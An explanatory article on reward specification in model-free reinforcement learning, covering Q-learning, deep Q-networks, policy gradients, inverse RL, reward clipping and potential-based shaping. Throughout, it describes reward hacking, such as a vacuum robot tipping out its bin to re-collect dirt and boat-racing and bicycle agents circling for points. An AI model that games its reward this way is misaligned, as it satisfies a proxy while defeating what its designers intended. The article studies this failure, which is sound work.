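# Reward specification and reward misspecification in model-free reinforcement learning

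## What is a reward in model-free reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. The reward is a number that a rule, called the reward function, outputs after each action. Training adjusts the agent to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Unlike in supervised learning, the agent gets no examples of correct actions. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games and robots, and AI companies now use it to train large language models. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns what to do directly from experience, without a model that predicts how the environment will respond.

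A reward function may express the designer's intended result well or badly. Training cannot correct a bad reward function, because the rewards are its only information about that result. Reward specification means choosing the reward function, and reward misspecification means choosing one that favours the wrong behaviour.

### A robot with six states

An imaginary robot vacuum cleaner works in a room with five patches of dirt. The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action, which here is the number of dirty patches on the floor, from 0 to 5. At each time step, the robot takes one of three actions: vacuum up a patch, wait, or empty all the dirt in its bin back onto the floor. The designer wants a clean room and writes a reward function that seems to express this goal. It gives a reward of 1 whenever a sensor registers dirt entering the bin and 0 otherwise.

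A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Vacuum while there is dirt, then wait" is a policy for this robot. A policy may also involve chance, in which case it gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

The return is the quantity that the agent learns to make large. It is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

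The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the policy just described earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.10, and nothing after that. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The discount also sets how far ahead the agent looks, and at γ = 0 only the next reward matters. In tasks that break into separate episodes, such as games, designers can omit the discount and add up the rewards.

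Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, every transition probability is 0 or 1. If a worn brush missed one patch in ten, vacuuming with three dirty patches would leave two with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1.

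The framework also makes a substantive assumption, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Expressing goals this way has proved flexible in practice, but the hypothesis leaves open how to find the number.

### The Q-function and Q-learning

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew it would need nothing else, since in every state it could take the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates these values from experience. For the robot it keeps a table of 18 entries, one for each of the three actions in each of the six states, and after every step it corrects one of them:

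Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is a new estimate of the action's value that combines the reward received with the table's current estimate of later rewards.

Suppose five patches are dirty, and the table's entry for vacuuming in that state is 2. The robot vacuums, gets a reward of 1 and is left with four dirty patches, a state whose highest entry is 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 more than the old entry. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new entry is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

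The reward enters the update only as the r in the target, and no term represents whether a room is clean. If the reward function had output 0 for the same step, the target would have been 4.5 and the new entry 2.25. The 5 is an estimate built from rewards on earlier steps, so after long training the whole table is an accumulation of discounted rewards.

The agent must also explore, because if it always took the action that currently looked best, it might never discover a better one. Commonly, the agent acts at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The table provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

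Those correct values make the robot behave in a way the designer did not intend. When the floor is clean, tipping out the bin earns no immediate reward but restores five patches of dirt, each worth a reward. The table converges to about 7.87 for tipping out and 7.08 for waiting. The trained robot therefore vacuums five patches, empties the bin onto the floor and repeats this forever, for a return of about 8.74. It can learn this without being programmed to do it. A few random tries at tipping out are enough, because the update then carries the value of the dirt back to the action that restored it.

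### Deep Q-networks

A table works for six states but not for a video game, where the screen can show more pictures than any computer could list. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and outputs one Q-value for each action the game allows. It needs several frames because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. The reward is the change in the game's score (clipped to +1 or −1 during training). Each learning step adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the same target as before, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

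Replacing the table with a neural network causes problems. Successive frames are very similar, whereas the usual methods for training networks assume independent examples, and a weight change that improves the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. The convergence proof covers only tables. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the belief that the proof extends to neural networks as one of the pitfalls for practitioners. Earlier researchers had found that the estimates could diverge.

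Mnih and colleagues dealt with much of this with a replay buffer. The program stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) from the most recent million frames and trains on random batches of 32. Random sampling avoids training on runs of similar neighbouring frames, and the program can use each transition in many updates. A later version of the algorithm, from 2015, added a target network, a frozen copy of the Q-network that supplies the max Q(s′, a′) term and is updated to match the live weights only at intervals. Without it, each update to the Q-network would also change the target it is being trained towards.

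Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings for all seven games they tried, and their agent beat the earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. More important for understanding rewards, the replay buffer stores the reward function's outputs on transitions the agent experienced, but not the function itself. Two reward functions that agreed on every stored transition would therefore produce the same trained network, however much they differed elsewhere.

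### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function. The policy is a network with weights θ that outputs a probability for each action. The agent acts and collects a return G, and training then changes the weights in proportion to (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s). Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state. Actions that led to better returns than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable. The reward enters the update only through G. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are policy-gradient methods, and developers commonly use them and their variants for model-free training of language models. In that setting, the state is the text so far, the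 action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete. PPO limits how much a single update can gain by moving an action's probability away from its previous value. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it doesn't need to train a second network to estimate the baseline.

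### What "model-free" leaves out

Model-based methods estimate the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), and often the reward for each step, then plan by working out the consequences of possible actions before taking any. A model-based robot would learn that vacuuming turns three dirty patches into two and that tipping out the bin turns zero dirty patches into five. A model-free robot learns only that one action has turned out to be worth 7.87 and another 7.08, with no representation of what either does to the floor.

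A method can train in a simulator and still be model-free. DQN trains on an Atari emulator, but Mnih and colleagues point out that it only draws samples from the emulator and never estimates how the emulator works.

When a designer changes the reward, a model-based agent can keep its estimate of the transitions and plan again with the new reward. A model-free agent's Q-function combines the old reward and the workings of the environment into one number per action, so the agent has to revise those numbers through further training. Both kinds of agent need a reward from somewhere, since "model-free" refers only to the lack of a transition model and not to the source of the reward.

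### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. Often nobody has written it down, and for many tasks nobody could. The proxy reward is the function the designer trains the agent on, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it from data. For the robot, we can write down both. The proxy counts dirt entering the bin. For the true reward, we use minus the number of dirty patches left on the floor after each step, so a clean floor scores 0 and a dirty floor scores less. With γ = 0.9 and five dirty patches at the start, three policies compare as follows.

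| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | −50 |
| Vacuum five patches, then wait | 4.10 | −9.05 |
| Vacuum five patches, tip out the bin, repeat | 8.74 | −25.6 |

Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and true reward that changes how policies rank. Many differences are harmless by this definition. For example, doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the ranking stays the same. The robot's proxy is misspecified because it ranks the third policy above the second.

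It is also a good proxy for many policies. Removing a patch of dirt improves the true reward by 1 at that step and at every later one, which is worth ten times a single reward at this discount. So for any policy that never tips out the bin, the true return is ten times the proxy return, minus 50, and the two functions rank all such policies in the same order. A designer who tested the reward only on robots that vacuum and wait, quickly or slowly, would find no fault in it. The reward is faulty only for policies that tip out the bin, a behaviour she had no reason to think of but that training explores as readily as any other.

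Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward and low true reward by exploiting the difference between them. The robot that tips out its bin is hacking its reward, as was a well-known boat-racing agent that circled for points without finishing the race. A reward function can be misspecified without the agent hacking it. A robot that never happened to try tipping out its bin would train on the same faulty reward and leave the room clean. More exploration or longer training could then increase the proxy return while making the result worse by the designer's standards.

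## Do model-free methods such as deep Q-learning still need a hand-specified reward?

Deep Q-learning and other model-free methods need a reward, but nobody has to write it by hand. The Q-learning update uses a numerical reward at every step, which can come from a formula, a trained network or a person pressing keys. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-learning agent whose replay buffer held no rewards, because a separate network computed them as needed during training.

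Each source of reward leaves a person something different to decide.

| Source of the reward | How the number arises | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A game's own score | The program reads the change in score | Whether a high score is the aim, how to rescale it, when an episode ends |
| A programmed formula | Code computes it from measurements | Every term and its weight |
| A reward model fitted to preferences | A network trained on people's comparisons outputs it | Who compares, what they see, what instructions they get |
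| Inverse reinforcement learning | A program infers a reward function from demonstrations | Who demonstrates, and what to assume about their mistakes |
| Reaching a goal | The program compares the current state with a goal | The goal, and what counts as close to it |
| Intrinsic motivation | The program measures novelty, surprise or diversity | Which measure to use, and its weight against the task |
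| Code written by a language model | The language model turns a task description into a formula | The description, and which draft to keep |
| An automatic check | A test or answer key marks the result | The tests or the answers |

Writing the reward as a formula leaves the most decisions to the designer. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward combines a bonus for not falling, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. The designer had to choose those three terms and decide how much effort a metre of progress is worth. Other sources of reward replace some of these decisions with data or a general-purpose measure.

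### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function itself, by searching for one under which an expert's behaviour would be good. It suits tasks that people can do but can't easily put into a formula, such as driving considerately. Any reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep Q-learning, can then train on the inferred reward function.

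The main difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person steers the vacuum robot from the previous section to clean up all five patches of dirt and then wait. This policy is the best one if the reward is minus the number of dirty patches. It is also the best if the robot gets a reward of 1 for each patch that enters the bin and a penalty of 5 for tipping the bin out. A reward that is always 0 fits too, since it makes all policies equally good. The three rewards would lead to different behaviour in a new room. For example, if the room had a door that the robot could shut to keep dirt out, only the reward that counts dirty patches would favour shutting it.

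Early methods looked for the reward function under which the demonstrations beat every other policy by the widest margin, which excludes a reward of 0 for everything. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, instead assumes that the expert usually chooses well but sometimes does not. In its basic form, it gives each possible run τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, the probability

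P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the run and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs. If only three runs were possible, with total rewards of 4, 3 and 0, the expert would choose them with probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The program then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Each adjustment raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current reward function predicts the expert would do.

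The program can compute Z in small tasks but has to estimate it from samples in large ones. Later methods train two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output supplies the agent's reward. The agent earns more reward by behaving more like the expert, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Yu and colleagues explain that applying the discriminator to whole runs makes training very noisy, so adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) applies it to individual pairs of state and action.

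All of this depends on the formula for P(τ), which assumes that experts are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it loses them. A driver who brakes late out of habit does not fit this assumption, and the program would infer that late braking earns reward. The demonstrations also contain little information about situations that the expert never entered.

### Rewards for reaching a goal

When the designer can show the state she wants, for example with a photograph of a tidy table, the reward can be 1 if the agent has reached that state and 0 otherwise. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy also takes the goal as input, so one network can learn to reach many goals.

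This reward is easy to state but hard to learn from, because an agent that never happens to reach the goal gets 0 at every step. Designers therefore often use a distance instead:

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here φ and ψ turn the state s and the goal g into lists of numbers, and d measures how far apart those lists are. The designer has to choose d. Straight-line distance is simple, but in a maze it gives more reward at a dead end beside the goal than on the longer route that reaches the goal. Temporal distance, roughly the number of steps needed to get from s to g, avoids this problem, but the program usually has to learn it from experience.

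Small details of the reward also affect what the agent learns. Suppose the vacuum robot's goal is a clean floor. If it gets a reward of 1 at every step on which the floor is clean, it learns to vacuum and wait. If it gets 1 only when the floor becomes clean, and the episode continues, it can earn more by tipping out the bin and cleaning up again.

### Intrinsic motivation

Intrinsic motivation means rewarding an agent for some property of its own experience, such as novelty, instead of for progress on a task. The idea comes from psychology, where Harry Harlow observed in 1950 that monkeys would work on puzzles without any outside reward. Ibarz and colleagues call the machine version "reward-free learning", but the agent still receives a number to maximise, and only the task reward is missing.

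The simplest measure of novelty is a count, n(s), of how many times the agent has visited a state. The program gives the agent a bonus such as 1/√n(s), which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Exact repeats are rare when the states are images, so programs group similar images or estimate how common each kind of image has been.

A program can reward surprise by training a network to predict the next state and using the prediction error as the reward. The agent is still model-free if it never uses the predictions to plan. A well-known weakness of this method is that the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching random noise, such as television static, because the noise stays unpredictable. Some methods instead train several predictors and reward the agent according to how much their predictions differ. With enough data, the predictors converge on the same average for the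 noise, and the bonus shrinks.

Skill-diversity methods reward the agent for behaviours that are easy to tell apart. At the start of each episode, the program picks one of, say, ten labels z and feeds it to the policy. A second network, q, predicts the label from the states the agent visits. A common reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking that label. If q gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, no better than chance, the reward is 0. At 0.8, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. Training tends to produce ten distinct behaviours, and a person or a later stage of training then has to find a use for them.

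None of these measures depends on what the designer wants. With a count bonus alone, the vacuum robot would keep tipping out its bin, because that is the only way to get from a clean floor back to states it has visited less often. Designers therefore often combine the intrinsic reward r_int with the task reward r_ext. Yu and colleagues write the combination as r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where the weight λ must also be chosen.

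### Design choices behind a game score

Even a game's score, which seems to leave a designer the least to decide, can be altered before the agent learns from it. The makers of the Atari games fixed the scoring decades ago, but Mnih and colleagues clipped every gain to 1 and every loss to −1 during training and used the real score only for testing. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100. After clipping, the agent receives 1 for either, so three dots count for more than one cherry.

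Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use one learning rate for every game. Maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed why a single learning rate is hard to use with raw scores. Doubling the targets doubles both the errors and the weights in the network's last layer, so it quadruples the updates to the layers below. Across 57 games, the typical size of the gradients, which determine the updates, varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by almost four with clipped ones.

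Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. In effect, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores rather than how many points it scores. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. Under the clipped reward, knocking down one pin earns the same reward as knocking down ten, so any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. If the aim is a high score, the clipped reward is a misspecified proxy, even though the environment supplied the original reward.

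Van Hasselt and colleagues tried removing the clipping with Pop-Art, a method that trains on raw rewards but continually rescales the network's targets to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each time the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts, which are worth up to 1,600 points each. With clipped rewards, a ghost is worth no more than a pellet. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, relative to human play, was +0.4%, and the mean was +34%.

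On some games, learning from the raw score made the agent worse. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot down the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards, which track the score less closely, ignored the mothership, shot at everything else that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents disregard rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

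Pohlen and colleagues kept the raw rewards and compressed the Q-values instead. Their target is

h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′))), with h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The inverse function h⁻¹ turns the next Q-value back into points. The program then adds the raw reward and compresses the total. Totals of 30 and 100 points become about 4.9 and 10.0, so the larger total still counts for more. Pohlen and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if the environment is deterministic. It may change if outcomes are random. An even chance of 100 points or nothing averages 50 points, but its average compressed value is about 5.0, which is less than the 5.8 for a certain 40 points, so the agent would take the 40. Their full agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. However, it also learned from human demonstrations and used a discount of 0.999, so the result does not isolate the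 effect of removing clipping.

Compressing values became the most common way to handle raw Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Agent57* (2020), which describes the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, also uses this method. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards to −1, 0 and 1 when training Atari agents, and reports their raw scores.

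Researchers make other choices that affect what an Atari agent learns to maximise. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that they train with a discount but report undiscounted scores. They also decide whether losing a life ends a training episode. If it does, the training target includes no reward after that point, so the agent learns to treat losing any life as the end of the game. Castro found that this setting can change performance a great deal. Among common software libraries, it is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and StableBaselines3, so two teams could both report training a deep Q-network on the game's score even though they trained it on different objectives.

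### Are model-based agents better placed?

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, a model-based agent. DreamerV3 learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on sequences that the world model generates. The world model also predicts rewards, and according to *MuDreamer* (2024), it learns to do this from the rewards the environment gives. If those rewards are misspecified, making the world model more accurate does not correct them.

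*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that model-free and model-based methods give identical results in a simple case. When value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action, a model-free update for a given policy converges to the same values as a calculation from a learned model of rewards and transitions. Any error in the reward would therefore affect both in the same way.

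Learning a model also brings a new risk called model exploitation, in which a policy does well according to the model but badly in reality. Suppose the vacuum robot has the true reward, which is −1 for each dirty patch, but learned its world model on evenings when a person swept the room while the robot stood still. The model predicts that waiting will reduce five dirty patches to zero. According to the model, waiting earns 0 and vacuuming earns −9.05, so the robot waits. Waiting actually earns −50 because nobody is sweeping the real room.

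*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure in a way that matches an earlier definition of reward hacking. Two transition models are exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, given the same reward. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, given the same environment. (This describes a pair of functions, whereas reward hacking elsewhere in this account means the resulting behaviour.)

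The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. The proof uses discounted visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's expected return is the reward weighted by these counts. If policy A is better in reality but policy B looks better in the faulty model, a new reward function can be constructed by subtracting A's real visit counts from B's. B's return under this reward exceeds A's by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is always positive. The new reward therefore ranks B above A in the real environment, while the original reward ranks A above B.

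For the robot, A is vacuuming and then waiting, and B is waiting from the start. The new reward gives 10 for waiting in a room with five dirty patches and subtracts about 5.9 for waiting in a clean one, with smaller penalties for vacuuming. A robot that had a perfect model of the room but trained on this reward would make the same mistake as the robot with the faulty model. No designer would write such a reward, so this mathematical correspondence is not evidence that the two failures have the same practical remedy.

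A pair of reward functions can be hackable even when no error in a transition model could reverse the ranking of the policies they disagree about. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a left button, and another gives 1 whenever it presses a right button, whatever the state. With a discount of 0.9, always pressing left has a return of 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, and always pressing right has the opposite returns. The pair is hackable because the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. Neither policy's return depends on what the buttons do to the environment, so an error in a transition model could not change either ranking.

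Model errors are still hard to avoid. The paper shows that any two transition models that rank policies differently are exploitable when the agent can choose among all policies, unless one of them makes every policy equally good. This also holds among near-optimal policies. However, the paper limits how badly the rankings can conflict. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 1% in total variation distance. With a discount of 0.9, where the maximum return is 10, a policy that the model rates more than about 0.8 better than another cannot be more than about 0.8 worse in reality. With a discount of 0.99, the limit rises to about 50 out of 100, because small errors build up over a longer horizon. These results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

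A model-free agent that learns in the real environment has no learned transition model to exploit. If it trains in a simulator, it can exploit the simulator's errors instead, and robot controllers often exploit differences between simulated and real physics. Neither model-free nor model-based learning corrects a faulty reward. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for dirt entering its bin, it can earn more by tipping the bin out and collecting the dirt again. A model-free robot has to discover this by trial and error, while one with a perfect model of the room could plan it before trying it.

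## How do people write reward functions, and what makes it hard?

A reward function has to express the task, so that the best policy under it is the one the designer wants. It also has to guide learning, so that an agent starting with random actions finds that policy in a reasonable time. A reward that does one of these well often does the other badly.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, like the earlier reward of 1 for reaching a goal. For a robot that has to plug in a charger, the designer only has to define success, which leaves little room to misdescribe the task. But accidental successes can be very rare. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and the agent picks at random from three actions each time, it succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts.

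A dense reward gives feedback along the way, such as a little reward for each centimetre the plug moves towards the socket. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense rewards on 12 simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects on a table. Robots trained on a sparse reward succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 74% for those trained on the benchmark's dense rewards.

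The added hints can change the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. It earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer and lost none on the other half. Suppose the reward is 1 per metre of progress and the goal is 1,000 metres away, so riding straight there earns 1,000. A circle 40 metres across earns about 40 per lap, so the agent earns more by circling if it can stay upright for more than 25 laps.

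The weak point of a sparse reward is detecting success. A simulator gives the program the position of every object, but a real robot may have only a camera image. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot arm to reach a target and compared the effects of false positives, which reward the arm when it has not reached the target, and false negatives, which withhold the reward when it has. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

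Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that does not achieve the task, whereas an agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the others. Failures are also much more common than successes early in training. If one step in a hundred reaches the target, a false positive rate of 5% produces about five undeserved rewards for each deserved one. A false negative rate of 50% halves the number of deserved rewards but adds no undeserved ones.

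The errors in this test were random, so reaching the target still earned more on average than anything else. A camera that always registered one wrong pose as success would do more harm, because the agent could keep returning to that pose. Lin and colleagues avoided false positives by giving a reward only when the camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. Because exact matches almost never happen, the researchers often replaced the goal during training with the image the robot had reached, which turned about 45% of the training examples into successes.

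### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to make a task easier to learn. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a form of shaping that cannot cause the bicycle's problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

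F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof rests on a cancellation. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

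As an example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 5 and 10. It can loop from A to B to C and back to A, or stop at C, where the true reward is 1 for each step it stays. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Move | True reward | Extra reward for progress only | Potential-based extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
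| C to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stay at C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

If the designer rewards progress but ignores retreat, each lap from A earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and circling forever is worth about 35.1. Going to C and staying there is worth 17.6, of which 8.1 is true reward, so the agent circles.

With potential-based shaping, the extra reward for a lap is 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The extra reward for going to C and staying there also adds up to 0, so the choice between them depends only on the true reward, which favours staying by 8.1 to 0. The discount in the formula is essential, because if the designer used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the extra reward for each lap would be 5 + 4.5 − 8.1 = 1.4.

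Shaping can still help a great deal, even though the extra reward cancels in the end, because the agent receives it earlier than the true reward. The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, which here is 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. The true and extra rewards then add up to 0 for the best move in every state and to less than 0 for any other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning.

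The guarantee requires designers to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. Otherwise, if an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and the agent gains by finishing in a state with high potential. The proof also covers only optimal policies, so a misleading potential can still worsen the policy that a neural network reaches after limited training. Finally, shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward even if that reward is misspecified, so the vacuum robot would still do best by tipping out its bin, whatever potentials the designer added.

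### What a reward function cannot express

Potential-based shaping assumes that the designer already has a reward that expresses the task. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, such a reward exists for every goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined whether this holds for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The rankings can leave some pairs uncompared. For each kind of description, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

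One of their examples has two states and two actions, and accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. For instance, a robot might visit two rooms in turn and either lock the door or leave it open in each. The state records only which room it is in. The designer is equally happy with any policy that locks at least one door. For all three acceptable policies to be optimal, leaving the door open must be as good as locking it in each room, which makes leaving both doors open optimal too.

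A reward of 1 for each locked door nearly matches the designer's preferences. With a discount of 0.9, locking both doors earns 10, locking only the first room's door earns 5.3, locking only the second's earns 4.7, and locking neither earns 0. The unacceptable policy, locking neither, earns the least. But the other three earn different amounts even though the designer is indifferent among them, so the trained robot will always lock both.

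Other tasks do not allow even this, such as making the doors match, with both locked or both open. Each policy's return is the sum of what it earns in the two rooms. The returns of the two matching policies therefore add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched policies, so no reward can make both matching policies score higher than both mismatched ones. If the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, the designer can express the task by giving a reward of 1 for doing the same again. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists.

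In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They object to defining a goal by the policies that achieve it because, they argue, the agent has little left to work out if the goal already specifies the behaviour. They give five axioms that determine which preferences a reward can represent. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

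| Axiom | What it requires | Someone whose preferences break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options can be compared, even if they come out equal | A judge who can't weigh justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B does not change which is better | A parent who would rather toss a coin for the only sweet than give it to either child |
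| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An owner who accepts no risk of injury, however small, for a cleaner floor |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) | A designer who wants two doors to match |

The designer with the two doors breaks the last axiom. She has no preference between "lock" and "open" on their own, but she prefers "lock" after the robot has locked the first door, and multiplying a preference of zero strength by any factor still gives zero.

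Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from step to step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is the value of a history, and t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward still exists. It is the change in u that each new step brings, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

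*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) instead derives conditions for three kinds of task, with a fixed discount. Multi-objective tasks have several aims that the designer does not simply add up, and risk-sensitive tasks depend on more than the average outcome. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might always have to be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there.

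### Rewards with memory

Many everyday instructions specify an order, such as "clean the bedroom before the kitchen", and a reward function needs some memory to express them. A reward machine provides this memory through a small set of internal states, each of which can have its own reward function. For this instruction, the machine starts in a state called "bedroom next" and moves to "kitchen next" when the bedroom is clean. Cleaning the kitchen earns a reward only in the "kitchen next" state.

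The agent needs to observe the machine's state as well as the room. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that an earlier system hid this state, so the same action in the same situation could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could detect. When the agent observes both, the reward depends only on the current combined state and the action, so ordinary Q-learning works.

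A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot check that a robot has gone south exactly as far as it earlier went north if that distance has no upper bound. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this limit by writing the task in a language with variables, which can store the northward distance for comparison with the southward one.

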